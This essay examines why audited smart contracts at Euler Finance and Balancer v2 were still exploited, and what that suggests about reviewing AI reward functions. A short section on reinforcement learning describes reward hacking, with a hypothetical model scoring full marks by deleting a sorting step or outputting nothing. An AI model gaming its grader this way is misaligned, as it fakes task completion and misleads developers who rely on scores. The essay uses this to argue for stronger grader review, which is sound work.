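# Audited code that was exploited anyway, and what it suggests about reviewing reward functions in AI training

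## What a security review promises

A software security audit is a paid review of specified code by outside specialists, who produce a written report. Organisations buy audits before they trust code with money, votes or secrets, but thieves have still taken hundreds of millions of dollars from code that respected firms had reviewed. The lending service Euler Finance lost $200 million in March 2023, according to *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025). *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) lists Euler and KyberSwap, an exchange that lost about $56 million, as services that attackers broke into after earlier reviews.

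AI developers train models partly by having a program score the model's work, then adjusting the model to score higher. If the scoring program has a flaw, the model can learn to collect points without doing the work. Nobody yet knows how far outside reviewers could vouch for such a program, but software audits have a longer record to judge by.

Much of that record comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money according to rules in their code. They run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A protocol is a financial service made of smart contracts. Protocols make useful test cases because the code is usually public, its owners typically cannot change it once it is live, and nobody can reverse a transaction. A flaw that reviewers missed therefore tends to show up as a loss whose date and amount are known.

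### How an audit runs

A security review starts with an agreement on which files, version and questions the reviewers will cover. Security Alliance's *Manual Review*, a community guide still in draft, tells the client and reviewer to pick one commit (a saved version of the codebase) and freeze it. Santagata (2025), head of marketing at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, describes the same first step there. The audit covers only that commit, not later changes, however small. Team Finance, a case collected by Qasse and colleagues, lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function that its developers had added after the audit.

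At least two OpenZeppelin auditors then read the same code line by line, looking for logical errors, functions that unauthorized people could call, and assumptions specific to the project. Automated tools also check the code. Static analysis scans it without executing it and flags known bad patterns. Dynamic analysis runs the code in a controlled setting. One form, fuzz testing, runs the program on many random inputs to see what breaks.

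Landsman and colleagues describe a further stage, economic analysis, in which the auditor studies interest rates, collateral rules and users' incentives to see whether the logic allows manipulation. The code may run exactly as written and still let one user profit at the others' expense. Of all the stages, this one is the most similar to reviewing AI scoring code.

Reviewers report each problem as a finding, usually with a severity rating. zkSecurity (2026), a firm that reviews cryptographic code, uses "high" for problems that need fixing, perhaps urgently, and "low" mostly for problems an attacker could exploit only in contrived circumstances. The rating helps the client decide what to fix first, but it can be badly wrong. An auditor of Uranium Finance, an exchange, initially rated an arithmetic bug low. The team later realized the bug was critical and wrote a fix, but the unfixed version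 was still live when an attacker took about $50 million in 2021.

The client's developers fix the problems, and the auditors check the fixes (OpenZeppelin includes one round of these checks). The auditors then issue a final report, which is sometimes public. The process often takes weeks and occasionally months.

Smart contract auditors need no licence and have no agreed standard, whereas financial auditors must be licensed and follow standards that regulators enforce. Qasse and colleagues examined 160 smart contract audit reports by 26 firms and found that all of them described their findings and 90% stated a scope, but only 26% defined their severity ratings. They found that only 0.6% identified the exact code version, which is hard to believe. In a second sample of 14 reports from less prolific firms, all 14 defined severity and six gave a version. The researchers worked largely from section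 headings, so they may have missed commit identifiers in scope tables. Even going by the higher figure, more than half of the reports in the smaller sample left readers unsure which code the auditors had read.

The advertising for audits is more confident than the small print. Santagata offers a process that "leaves no stone unturned". After two consultants spent a week on code behind the Zcash digital currency in June 2026, zkSecurity warned that an absence of findings in some area "should not be read as a guarantee that it is free of issues". zkSecurity's wording is the accurate one. About half of the reports in the larger sample state some limitations.

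### Audits, penetration tests, bounties and proofs

An auditor reads one version of the source code for a few weeks, usually for a fixed fee, so the firm generally earns the same for ten serious findings as for none. Its incentive to look hard is its reputation. Landsman and colleagues estimate that audit firms lose about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a breach at a client, but they detected no loss at six or twelve months.

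A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a running system. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes assessors who mimic real attacks to get round a system's security features. They test the whole installation, including misconfigured servers and sometimes careless staff, whereas an auditor mostly reads code. The client pays for their time and normally limits the test to an agreed number of days. The client may also forbid certain tools or hours, since a real attack can break a live system. NIST notes that testers run short of time as a result, while attackers "can take whatever time they need".

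A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Independent researchers test the live system, and the owner pays them according to the severity of what they find, or nothing if they find no flaws. This ties pay to results more closely than a fixed fee does, but it leaves the owner with little idea of how hard anyone has looked. A year without reports could mean that the code is sound or that the bounty is unattractive. Fixed-fee audits and bounties are mostly used at different stages. In the data of Landsman and colleagues, fixed-fee firms carried out over 91% of the audits before launch, and bounty hunters carried out 77% of those after it.

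Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that code, or a model of it, meets a written specification. The specification often consists of invariants, properties that must hold after every operation, such as "no borrower owes more than their collateral covers". Owners pay specialists to write the specification and construct the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows and holds as long as the code and specification stay the same.

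A formal proof can miss a bug because the specification may leave out a property that matters, or the model may differ from the code that actually runs. zkSecurity proved a central part of the Zcash code correct, but acknowledges that its staff translated that part by hand, with AI help, and that no automated check confirms the translation matches the original. Donald Knuth joked about this kind of risk in 1977 with the line "I have only proved it correct, not tried it," which is quoted in University of Washington lecture slides from 2014.

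### What a failed search shows

In 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing could reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions, since a tester can in principle try every input to a function that accepts only a finite set of them. Few programs that guard large sums can be tested this way.

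*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) generalizes the remark. A single theft disproves the claim that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, but no observation can prove it, because the claim covers the whole of the future. A decade without a theft is consistent with a sound system, and also with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Formal proof does not remove the difficulty, because every proof of security assumes limits on what attackers can do, and a successful attack may be the first sign that the assumption was false. The argument also applies to the security industry's own warnings. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even more years without incident could not refute someone who insisted that the password was unsafe. Likewise, no evidence could refute the claim that a protocol needs an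 audit to be secure.

A clean report is evidence that the code is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such a review catches a serious flaw when there is one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all codebases of some type contain a serious flaw and that a review catches it 70% of the time. Of every 100 codebases, 50 are sound and 15 have a flaw that the reviewers miss, so 65 get a clean report and 15 of those 65 are flawed. The clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to about 23%. With a catch rate of 90%, the chance would be about 9%. Someone has to measure both the share of flawed codebases and the catch rate, and a disclaimer gives the client neither. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a compatible lesson from the philosophy of science, arguing that security claims should develop as theories do in Karl Popper's account, by changing in response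 to counterexamples.

The attacker also has an easier task, because an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw while a defender must find them all. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with an imaginary product that contains a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, the defender, can test for ten million.

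Paddy can expect to find one bug in the first year (a million bugs, times 1,000 hours, divided by a billion). The same calculation gives Brian about 10,000 bugs, and a chance of about 1% that Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what the inputs yield, which overstates the defender's chances. At about 1% a year, Brian would need almost 70 years to have an even chance of finding that bug, and by then Paddy would have found dozens more.

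The model assumes that bugs are numerous, independent and equally hard to find, and that both sides find them at random. An auditor who reads line by line does better than random. Anderson also suggests reasons the model's conclusion might not hold. Perhaps only a small share of the bugs affect security, though he thinks this changes little. One repair may remove a whole class of bugs. Or the critical part of the system may be small enough for people to find every bug in it. Smart contract auditors are betting on this last possibility, since a protocol is tiny compared with an operating system of 35 million lines, and so would anyone who hoped to certify a scoring script for AI training.

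### The audit-to-exploit gap

An exploit is the use of a flaw to make a system do what its owners did not intend. The audit-to-exploit gap is the difference between what a review reported and the exploitable flaws the system turned out to have.

Auditors are not to blame for every exploit of audited code. The auditors of Team Finance never saw the function that cost its users their money, and at Uranium the problem was the severity rating and the timing of a release. A flaw counts against the auditors' reading of the code only if it was in scope, was present in the version they reviewed, and went unreported. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether more or better reviewing would have helped, though it is little comfort to users who had heard that experts had checked the service.

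It also matters who found the flaw. A thief may exploit it first, or a friendly researcher may report it and the owners repair it before anyone loses anything. The earlier review missed something exploitable in both cases, so both belong in the gap, but only the theft is evidence of harm. An account of any single case has to state which of the two happened. The distinction isn't always clear. Whoever took $600 million from PolyNetwork, a service for moving assets between blockchains, in August 2021 later returned most of it and claimed to have been exposing security flaws.

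Counting only thefts would understate how many flaws audits miss, because a theft requires a motive and an opportunity as well as a flaw. Including flaws found by people who reported them instead of exploiting them improves the count, but any count is still a minimum because it leaves out the flaws nobody has found yet.

### The same question about a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an AI model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model to score higher. The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the actions. The reward function is the rule that turns the policy's behaviour into a score. Grading code computes that score, or the score on a benchmark, and can be a set of tests, a script, or another AI model acting as judge. A training environment consists of a task and its tools, files and grading code. Reward hacking means earning a high score through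 a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to make slow programs faster. The training environment contains a program that sorts customer records by date, tools to edit and run it, and a grading script that times the edited program and awards more points the sooner it finishes. The developer forgot to make the script check the output, so the model can get full marks by deleting the sorting step, which lets the program finish almost at once. A reviewer notices this and adds a check that the records come out in date order. A program that prints no records still passes, because an empty list is never out of order.

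The auditor of a lending protocol asks whether any sequence of transactions lets users withdraw money they have no right to. The reviewer of the grading script asks whether there is any way to score well without doing the task. One working trick is enough to show that the answer to either question is yes. To show that the grading script has no such trick, the reviewer would have to rule out every program the policy could write, and trying forty ideas rules out only those forty. The policy keeps producing attempts throughout training, and training reinforces the ones that score well, so a trick that turns up a few times by accident can become common.

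## Euler Finance: a missing check in a reviewed upgrade

Euler Finance was a lending protocol on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers paid for several audits before launching it in December 2021, offered up to $1 million to anyone who reported a critical flaw, and bought cover against theft. On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million through a function that an auditor had reviewed the year before. The function moved the right amounts to the right places, but the developers had left out a check at the end of it.

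### Collateral, debt and liquidation

A lending protocol pools deposits from some users and lends them to others. It cannot check a borrower's income or sue anyone, so borrowers must first deposit their own assets as collateral. BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024) explains that Euler kept its accounts in two kinds of token, one for a user's deposits and one for the user's debts.

Everyone's deposits depend on the invariant that a user's collateral still covers their debt after any operation that moves the user's assets. Jon Stephens, chief executive of the audit firm Veridise, explains that a borrower who owes more than the collateral is worth has no reason to repay, and selling the collateral would not clear the loan. The protocol's reserves can absorb some of the shortfall, called bad debt, and depositors lose the rest.

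Falling collateral prices can make a sound loan unsafe, so protocols let other users step in as liquidators. A liquidator takes over some of the debt and receives collateral worth more than that debt. This discount is the liquidator's reward. On Euler the discount grew as the borrower's position worsened, up to a maximum of 20%, so liquidation cost the borrower little if the loan was only slightly in trouble. Euler Labs, the company that built the protocol, says its liquidation system cut borrowers' costs more than tenfold in some cases.

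### A small repair

The exploited function was introduced as part of a bug fix. In 2022 an outside researcher reported a flaw through the bounty programme that all of Euler's earlier auditors had missed. When a market had no depositors yet, someone could distort its internal exchange rate and take the first deposit. Euler Labs expected any losses from this flaw to be minimal, but decided to fix it anyway.

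The fix worked for new markets but not for some existing ones. To correct the exchange rate in those markets, the developers added a function called donateToReserves, which let a user give part of a deposit to the protocol's reserves. The change went to Euler's token holders as proposal eIP-14 and was live by July 2022.

The new function confirmed that the user had enough to give, reduced the user's balance and credited the reserves, but left the user's debt unchanged. Unlike Euler's other functions for moving funds, it did not end with a solvency check, which would have cancelled the operation if the user's collateral no longer covered the debt.

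The developers had to add the check to each function by hand, and code without it still ran. According to the security firm Hacken, nobody had tested what happened when a user borrowed and then donated.

Reviewers of an upgrade tend to concentrate on the changed lines. Here those lines carried out a donation correctly, so a reviewer could check them and notice nothing wrong. But the change broke a rule of the whole system, and the reasons the rule mattered so much were in code that the upgrade did not touch.

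### Why giving money away looked harmless

In an example with invented figures, a user has deposited 100 and owes 80. The user donates 30, and a liquidator then takes the remaining collateral at the full 20% discount.

| | Collateral | Debt | Collateral minus debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the donation | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the donation | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| After the liquidation | 0 | 24 | −24 |

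The donation leaves 10 of the debt uncovered, which the solvency check would have prevented. The liquidator then receives collateral worth 70 for taking over 56 of the debt, leaving the other 24 with no collateral.

That is bad debt, but the 30 just donated to the reserves more than covers it. Someone who was both donor and liquidator would still lose money, starting with 20 of their own and ending with 14. With these numbers, the missing check lets users hurt only themselves, and BlockSec notes that ordinary users had no reason to donate.

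Two other features of Euler changed the result. First, users could borrow against their own deposits, up to 95% of the collateral's value, so someone with 5 of their own money could hold 100 of collateral and 95 of debt. The second feature was the growing discount. A 20% discount on a large amount of collateral can be worth far more than a stake of 5, so a person who controlled both accounts could come out ahead. The bad debt would then exceed the donation, and other depositors would lose the difference.

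The attacker did not need much capital. Flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, supplied the starting funds.

Euler deliberately allowed users to borrow against their own deposits and used a sliding discount, and neither feature was a flaw by itself. A reviewer could spot the missing check by reading donateToReserves. To see that it could lead to a $197 million loss, the reviewer also had to work out how the lending and liquidation rules would treat an account that was supposed to be impossible.

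### Who reviewed what

Most of the six auditors often mentioned in published accounts of the theft never reviewed the function, though the count of six is defensible. Euler's *Audits* names five firms that reviewed the protocol: Halborn, Solidified, ZK Labs, Certora and Sherlock. Euler (2021) reported that a joint audit by Solidified and ZK Labs in April and May 2021 found four minor problems and nothing critical. Counting that audit once gives four reports, which matches Euler's description of Sherlock's pre-launch audit as the fourth.

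Euler lists the sixth firm, Omniscia, as an auditor of separate contracts for distributing tokens, which Trail of Bits also examined while auditing another project. Some accounts also give a figure of ten audits, but a list of firms doesn't show how many separate reviews they carried out.

Most of these firms could not have found the flaw because the function did not exist when they reviewed the code. According to CryptoPotato, Omniscia said after the theft that the donation feature had been outside the scope of all its audits and that a different auditor had reviewed it. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) adds that Omniscia had checked only Euler's connection to Chainlink, which supplies prices.

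Sherlock, the other auditor, took responsibility for missing the flaw in its review of eIP-14, according to *Euler Finance*, an account of the theft on Rekt, a site that covers such losses. Euler Labs also says that its most recent auditor, which was also its insurer, reviewed the fix before the vote. Euler Labs was rebutting rumours that the function was unaudited or that the developers had planted it as a back door.

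Euler's developers sent the upgrade to Sherlock for review, and Sherlock passed it without reporting the flaw, which was in scope. The case therefore belongs in the audit-to-exploit gap. The rumours were plausible because unaudited changes are a common weakness. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) traces much of the money lost to problems outside the code that auditors had agreed to read, and most of Euler's auditors read code that did not contain the function.

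Sherlock was also well placed to find the missing check, because it had audited the whole protocol before launch and had already reviewed the lending and liquidation rules that made the omission dangerous. According to Euler, Sherlock's earlier report had found no critical issue that would lose funds in "reasonable usage of the Euler protocol". A reviewer also has to consider unreasonable usage, such as donating the collateral behind one's own loan.

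The bounty also failed to catch this flaw, although it had caught the smaller one. The function stayed on a public blockchain for eight months while Euler offered up to $1 million for a critical bug. A 20-year-old Argentinian who says he was the attacker told DL News that he had looked at about 20 projects first (*How Euler overcame 'fragilities' and came back from a $200m hack*, 2025). In private messages to Euler Labs, the attacker said he had not really considered claiming the bounty and had lacked the experience to know his options.

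### Sherlock's payout

Sherlock had money as well as its reputation at risk, because it sold insurance-like cover on the protocols it audited. The day after the theft, it agreed to pay Euler $4.5 million. Sherlock said that no crypto auditor had previously paid back millions for a vulnerability it had missed.

The sum was about 2% of the loss. The partnership began with $10 million of cover. The Block reported that the maximum had fallen to $7 million by the time of the attack, and a policy limit tied to the size of Sherlock's funds reduced the claim further. Euler's repayment plan shows about $4.4 million from Sherlock in its treasury.

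Sherlock, the auditor, had a weaker incentive to get the review right than Euler Labs argues. Euler Labs points to the stake of up to $10 million, but most of the risk fell on other people. Sherlock paid claims from a pool that outside investors, called stakers, funded in return for interest. The stakers could lose up to half their deposits on a single claim, but a separate group of security experts reviewed the code. Those experts could still lose their livelihoods if Sherlock failed, which was a real possibility after the Euler exploit.

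DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%* reported that Sherlock had about $3 million left in its pool to back $16.5 million of cover for almost a dozen protocols. Claims caused only part of the decline. Other losses included $4 million on a loan to a trading firm. But Sherlock had also charged far too little for its cover. Clients paid 3% of their cover each year, enough to fund one full claim per client about every 33 years. In 2023 attackers hit two of its clients, Euler and a protocol called Sentiment. Sherlock's co-founder Jack Sanford called payouts like Euler's "an existential risk to Sherlock's survival".

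One case cannot show whether financial liability makes auditors more careful, but it gives some idea of how an auditor priced the risk that remained after a clean report. The firm had read the code and set its premium on the assumption that serious failures would be rare. It later said they were more frequent than it had expected.

### Checks that might have caught it

Stephens would begin an audit by writing down what must always be true, before reading the code line by line. For a lending protocol, one such rule is that no operation may leave its caller insolvent. The auditor then lists every function that outsiders can call and that can change a balance, and confirms that each one checks solvency. The list includes functions that seem harmless, so a donation gets the same scrutiny as a withdrawal.

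Software can do much of this. Veridise wrote a rule for its code scanner that flags any function able to change a user's balance without reaching the solvency check. Stephens reports that the scanner flagged only donateToReserves in Euler's deposit contract. A fuzzer could look for the same failure by trying many sequences of operations until one left a user insolvent. Stephens also wants auditors of an upgrade to have time to study how the new code interacts with the old.

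Veridise sells audits and these tools, and it was writing about a flaw whose location was already known. Finding one famous bug with a rule written for that bug is an easy test. That result doesn't show how many flaws the scanner would miss in unfamiliar code or how many false alarms it would raise.

Still, the rule could have been stated without hindsight. In a study of the theft, a developer known as anajuliabit quotes it from a list of Euler's invariants and argues that testing it would have prevented the attack. The danger was also well known by 2022. Cream Finance, another lender, had lost about $130 million in October 2021 after an attacker manipulated prices to borrow far more than the collateral was worth.

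Verma disagrees about the tools, saying in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis*, written for the audit firm Zellic, that no automated tool can catch flaws in economic incentives and that finding them takes close knowledge of the particular protocol. That is too strong for Euler, where a simple scan could have found the missing check. But as Stephens accepts, a scan would not have shown that the omission was profitable, and a developer might well dismiss a warning about a function meant for giving money away. The safer policy is to treat any breach of the solvency rule as serious, even before anyone has worked out how to profit from it.

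BlockSec recommends monitoring live protocols for unusually large liquidations. The first theft from Euler took about $8.8 million, and the next came less than six minutes later, based on the times Euler Labs gives. An alarm could have saved most of the money, but only if a person or program had been ready to halt the protocol within those few minutes.

### The money comes back, and a second version

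After three weeks of negotiation, taunts and apologies, the attacker had returned almost all of the stolen funds, a total of 95,556 ether (Ethereum's currency) and about 43 million DAI, a token that tracks the dollar. Roughly 1,290 ether remained missing, most of it sent through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds have gone.

Euler Labs values the recovery at about $240 million, more than the attacker took, because ether had risen in the meantime. That total implies a price of about $2,060 per ether, but the company's own figures for the final day of returns imply about $1,800. At that price, the recovery was worth about $216 million, still more than the original loss.

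Users claimed their shares through a new contract. Zellic's *Euler* (2023) shows a two-day audit of that contract, with no findings above the informational level. The theft still did harm. Angle, a protocol with about $17 million in Euler, had a currency token that lost its peg. Euler Labs laid off some of its staff. Its chief technology officer later wrote on the Euler Labs site that "Trust was gone" when the second version launched, and that the company had to start again from nothing.

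That version went live in September 2024 after far more scrutiny. DL News counted 45 audits by 13 firms before the launch, and Euler later counted over 60 reviews by more than 16 firms, including reviews of related modules. The security budget was about $4 million. Euler split the protocol into smaller modules that reviewers could test separately and together, and brought in security researchers during the design stage. More than 600 people then entered a public competition to find flaws in the audited code, and they found none of high or medium severity.

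Euler also turned to formal verification. Certora, one of the original auditors, had two engineers work with the developers for six months and proved what Certora's *The Holy Grail* calls a key property of the new lending contracts. Euler summarises it as a rule that a user's health should change only if their balances or the prices of their assets change. Read literally, that rule would have permitted the 2023 donation, which changed a balance. Anyone relying on the proof needs to read the formal specification, because a one-sentence summary can omit the condition that matters.

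Finally, Euler put about $3.5 million into live contracts and invited people to try to take it. Nobody had succeeded after 13 days. But the first version's flawed function was public for eight months before anyone exploited it, and the protocol held $264 million by then.

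## Balancer v2: a rounding error reported four years before the theft

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts, where people trade tokens without a broker. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from its second version, v2, and from other projects running copies of the code. Euler's auditor had read the faulty function in Euler's code and reported nothing, whereas the security firm Trail of Bits had reported Balancer's faulty rounding in October 2021 but could not tell whether anyone could make money from it.

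### How a pool sets its prices

On Balancer, users trade against a pool of two or more tokens that other users have deposited. Each depositor holds a share of the pool. A formula sets the price from the amount of each token in the pool. The simplest such formula, for two tokens, requires that the product of the two amounts never fall.

Suppose a pool holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, and sets prices to keep the product of the two balances at 10,000. If a user buys 10 B, 90 B remain, so the pool needs 111.11 A and the user should pay 11.11 A. A pool that works in whole numbers must charge either 11 or 12. Charging 12 raises the product to 10,080 and the depositors gain a little, while charging 11 lowers it to 9,990 and they lose a little. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that rounding should favour the protocol over the user.

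Smart contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers. They record ether as a count of its smallest unit, which is a billionth of a billionth of one ether and normally worth almost nothing. When a calculation produces a fraction of a unit, the program drops the fraction.

Most of the pools the attackers drained were Composable Stable Pools, which Balancer built for tokens that trade near parity or at a known rate. One pool held ether and a token representing ether that earns interest, which was worth about 1.0581324 ether. Before applying its price formula, the pool multiplied amounts of the second token by that rate and rounded the result down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, use this rate to show how the size of the rounding error depends on the amount being multiplied.

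| Amount, in smallest units | Amount times the rate | Whole number the pool used | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.9 | 17,988,250 | under 0.00001% |

The pool lost less than one unit in each conversion, so the loss was large relative to the amount converted only when that amount was tiny. In a conversion of 17 units, rounding removed all of the token's extra value, leaving it priced as plain ether. The error was already negligible at 17 million units, which is only $17 of a typical dollar token.

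The pool also rounded in the wrong direction. When a user asked to receive an exact amount, the pool rounded that amount down before calculating the price, so it charged for slightly less than it sent. Certora says it should have rounded up.

The rounding error could matter only in a pool that was almost empty, and Balancer's designers had intended pools to keep a minimum stock. But Balancer also let users make a batch of trades and settle at the end. According to the developers' explanation in ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, a pool could temporarily fall below the minimum during such a batch, and the rounding errors then accumulated. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) notes that Balancer's preliminary report confirmed the loss of precision as the root cause. Batch settlement was a deliberate feature, as was borrowing against one's own deposits at Euler.

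### Counting the loss

Published estimates of the theft range from "more than $100 million" to about $130 million, partly because of timing. Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) appeared while the theft was still in progress, though it already cited an estimate of $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, counted $128.64 million on six blockchains, whereas Trail of Bits reports nine blockchains.

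The totals also differ in whether they include forks, the copies of Balancer's code that other projects ran under their own names. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* attributes about $113 million of the initial loss to Balancer itself, $12.4 million to the fork Bex and $3.8 million to another fork, Beets. The cost of the flaw includes all three losses, since the forks had copied the flawed code.

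*Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal to Balancer's token holders by Xeonus and 0xDanko, puts the recovered funds at about $8 million, plus $19.7 million that a separate service, StakeWise, had rescued and would return to users itself. But Balancer and Certora had removed about $4.1 million of the $8 million as a precaution from pools that the attackers had not yet reached. That money had not been stolen, so subtracting it from the amount stolen would understate the net loss.

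### The reviews and the code changes

Balancer lists 11 audits by four firms between March 2021 and May 2023 and warns, "Some of the contracts were modified after they were audited." The table shows the relevant reviews alongside the changes to the code. It draws on Balancer's list, dates from Brener and colleagues, and the account in Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*.

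| Date | Event | Bearing on the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audited the vault, which holds all the tokens, and the original pools | The code did not yet use exchange rates |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits reported on the same parts | It found other rounding problems |
| 16 July 2021 | Developers added exchange rates to a new type, the MetaStablePool | The rounding became dangerous |
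| 23 August–10 September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audited changes to the original stable pool and its mathematics | The new types of pool were out of scope |
| 1 September 2021 | Developers added the Linear Pool | It used exchange rates too |
| 20 September 2021 | Developers added the Stable Phantom Pool | They later renamed it the Composable Stable Pool |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reviewed the Linear Pool | It reported the rounding, with "undetermined severity" |
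| September 2022 | Trail of Bits and Certora completed reviews of the Composable Stable Pool | Neither reported the flaw as a danger |
| 3 November 2025 | Attackers drained the pools | |

Brener and colleagues write that the flaw was in code added after OpenZeppelin's audit had ended, which is true only of the first audit. By their own dates, the MetaStablePool had been in the repository for five weeks when the second audit began, and the Linear Pool was added during that audit. OpenZeppelin's auditors missed the flaw the second time because the client had asked them only about the original stable pool, and their answer about that pool was correct. The MetaStablePool was dangerous as well, and Balancer and Certora removed the $4.1 million from pools of this type.

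### A condition written in a comment

Balancer's developers knew their rounding was not strictly correct. In a comment beside the function that did the multiplication, they wrote that some amounts should be rounded up and others down, but that they rounded everything down because they expected the impact "to be minimal".

An earlier version of the comment, which Brener and colleagues also quote, gave the condition this depended on: "there's no rounding error unless" someone overrides the scaling factor, the number by which the function multiplied. At first the scaling factor only adjusted for tokens having different numbers of decimal places, so it was always a power of ten. Multiplying a whole number by a power of ten gives a whole number, which needs no rounding. Overriding the factor means substituting another calculation in a new type of pool, which the developers did when they brought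 in exchange rates in July 2021.

Brener and colleagues treat the condition as having later disappeared from the comment, but Certora prints the function with the condition still attached. Keeping it there would have made little difference to the program, because computers ignore comments. A developer writing a new type of pool could break the condition without opening the file that stated it. An automated test that failed whenever a scaling factor was not a power of ten would have forced someone to reconsider the rounding.

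A comment like this is a useful lead for auditors. The developers had written down an assumption that the code's safety depended on, and anyone reviewing a new pool could have searched for places where it no longer held, but only if both the new pool and the old function were in scope.

### "Undetermined severity"

Six months before its October 2021 review, Trail of Bits had used its fuzzer, Echidna, to find several rounding errors in the original pools, and had added an appendix to its report on how Balancer should manage them. The firm therefore had good reason to look for more. In the October review, it found a problem in how Linear Pools used Balancer's stable-pool math library, and numbered it TOB-BALANCER-004.

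The reviewers could not tell whether the rounding could be exploited in Linear Pools as Balancer had configured them. They said so in the rating and recommended fuzz tests to check the direction of every rounding step. Trail of Bits now says the attackers used the same vulnerability on the Composable Stable Pools.

The firm describes the October review as a review of Linear Pools, but Balancer's list gives its scope as "Linear Pool, Stable Phantom Pool". The Stable Phantom Pool was the predecessor of the pools the attackers drained. If the list is right, the reviewers examined both the flaw and the more vulnerable type of pool in the same engagement.

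As with Euler's missing check, a reviewer can spot the bad rounding by reading the code. To recognise it as exploitable, the reviewer also has to find a state of the pool in which the error is large, work out whether a user could create that state, and check that the gain would exceed the fees. At Balancer, the answers depended on batch settlement, which was part of the vault, not the pool. Trail of Bits observes that a loss of a token's smallest unit may look insignificant when a fuzzer first reports it.

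The undetermined rating was honest, and a confident "low" would have been worse. But such a rating leaves the client to decide whether to pay for the work needed to resolve it. Trail of Bits does not say whether Balancer ran the recommended tests.

OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a review of the exchange's first version, had already found that rounding errors did not always favour the pool. The auditors rated the problem low because the transaction fee would normally exceed anything a user could gain. But they also considered extreme cases, such as a user removing an extra 0.000004 of a token worth $1 million, which would gain $4 per transaction. If the fee were less than that, attackers could be expected to build bots to repeat the transaction until the pool was empty.

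The auditors advised making every rounding error favour the pool, so that nobody would need to worry about attackers who split or batched their transactions. In an ordinary pool this costs users almost nothing. By following the same advice in v2, developers could have fixed the rounding without first finding out whether anyone could exploit it.

Trail of Bits now argues that "rounding must favor the protocol" is too simple a rule because it can miss errors that arise over several operations. That may be true in general, but according to Certora's analysis, Balancer's code broke the simple rule.

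### Two reviews of the right pool

In September 2022, two firms completed reviews of the Composable Stable Pool, which had its final name by then. Trail of Bits excluded the stable-pool mathematics library from its review and said so in its report's section on coverage limits.

The exclusion only partly explains why the error was missed. The code quoted by OpenZeppelin and Certora shows that the pool rounds the amount in a helper function before applying its price formula, and that the new scaling factor is in the Composable Stable Pool contract. A reviewer could therefore have noticed the bad rounding without opening the library. Working out how much money it put at risk would have been much harder, because the price formula turned the small error into a wrong price.

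Certora's review took three months and combined formal verification with manual reading by two researchers. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists the contract as in scope and reports that the company's software proved the code correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Certora and Balancer had written. According to Certora's later analysis, the main rules were that users' shares could never add up to more than the total supply and that nobody could create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets.

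Neither rule limits the price of a trade, so a pool could satisfy both while repeatedly selling its tokens slightly too cheaply. Certora has since identified two rules that would have caught the flaw. One is that a user who swaps one token for another and back must never end up with more than they started with. The other is that no user operation may reduce the value of a share.

The rules sound obvious now, and Certora says it routinely proves such properties for other exchanges and lenders. According to its analysis, the proofs could have missed the problem even with better rules, because replacing the pool's mathematics with a simplified model makes a proof easier but can hide small rounding errors that compound.

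A depositor who checked Balancer's list first would have seen the Composable Stable Pool named twice, each time beside a respected firm. The list does not show that one firm left the mathematics library out of its review or that the other proved rules about the supply of shares. The depositor would have had to read the reports to learn this, and know enough about stable pools to see why it mattered.

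### A threat model that aged

Trail of Bits defends its 2021 rating partly by pointing to how thefts happened at the time. The largest thefts in 2021 came from stolen keys, weak access controls and tampered websites, and in 2022 attackers emptied several bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains. Thefts through rounding errors became common later. Attackers used one such error to empty the lender Hundred Finance in 2023 and exploited the same weakness in other protocols, including Sonne Finance in 2024.

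The firm rated the Linear Pools "Moderate" in 2021, but says it would now rate the arithmetic in any codebase without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak". The same code would get a worse report today because the reviewers know more about what attackers do.

This is a fair point about the industry, but it explains less about the firm's own judgement. Trail of Bits also says that its team considered rounding a significant and neglected risk in 2021, and that it reported a similar problem to another exchange, Uniswap, that year. A team that already took the danger seriously would not have left the severity open because others didn't take it seriously. The better explanation is that it was hard to work out what a one-unit error could do.

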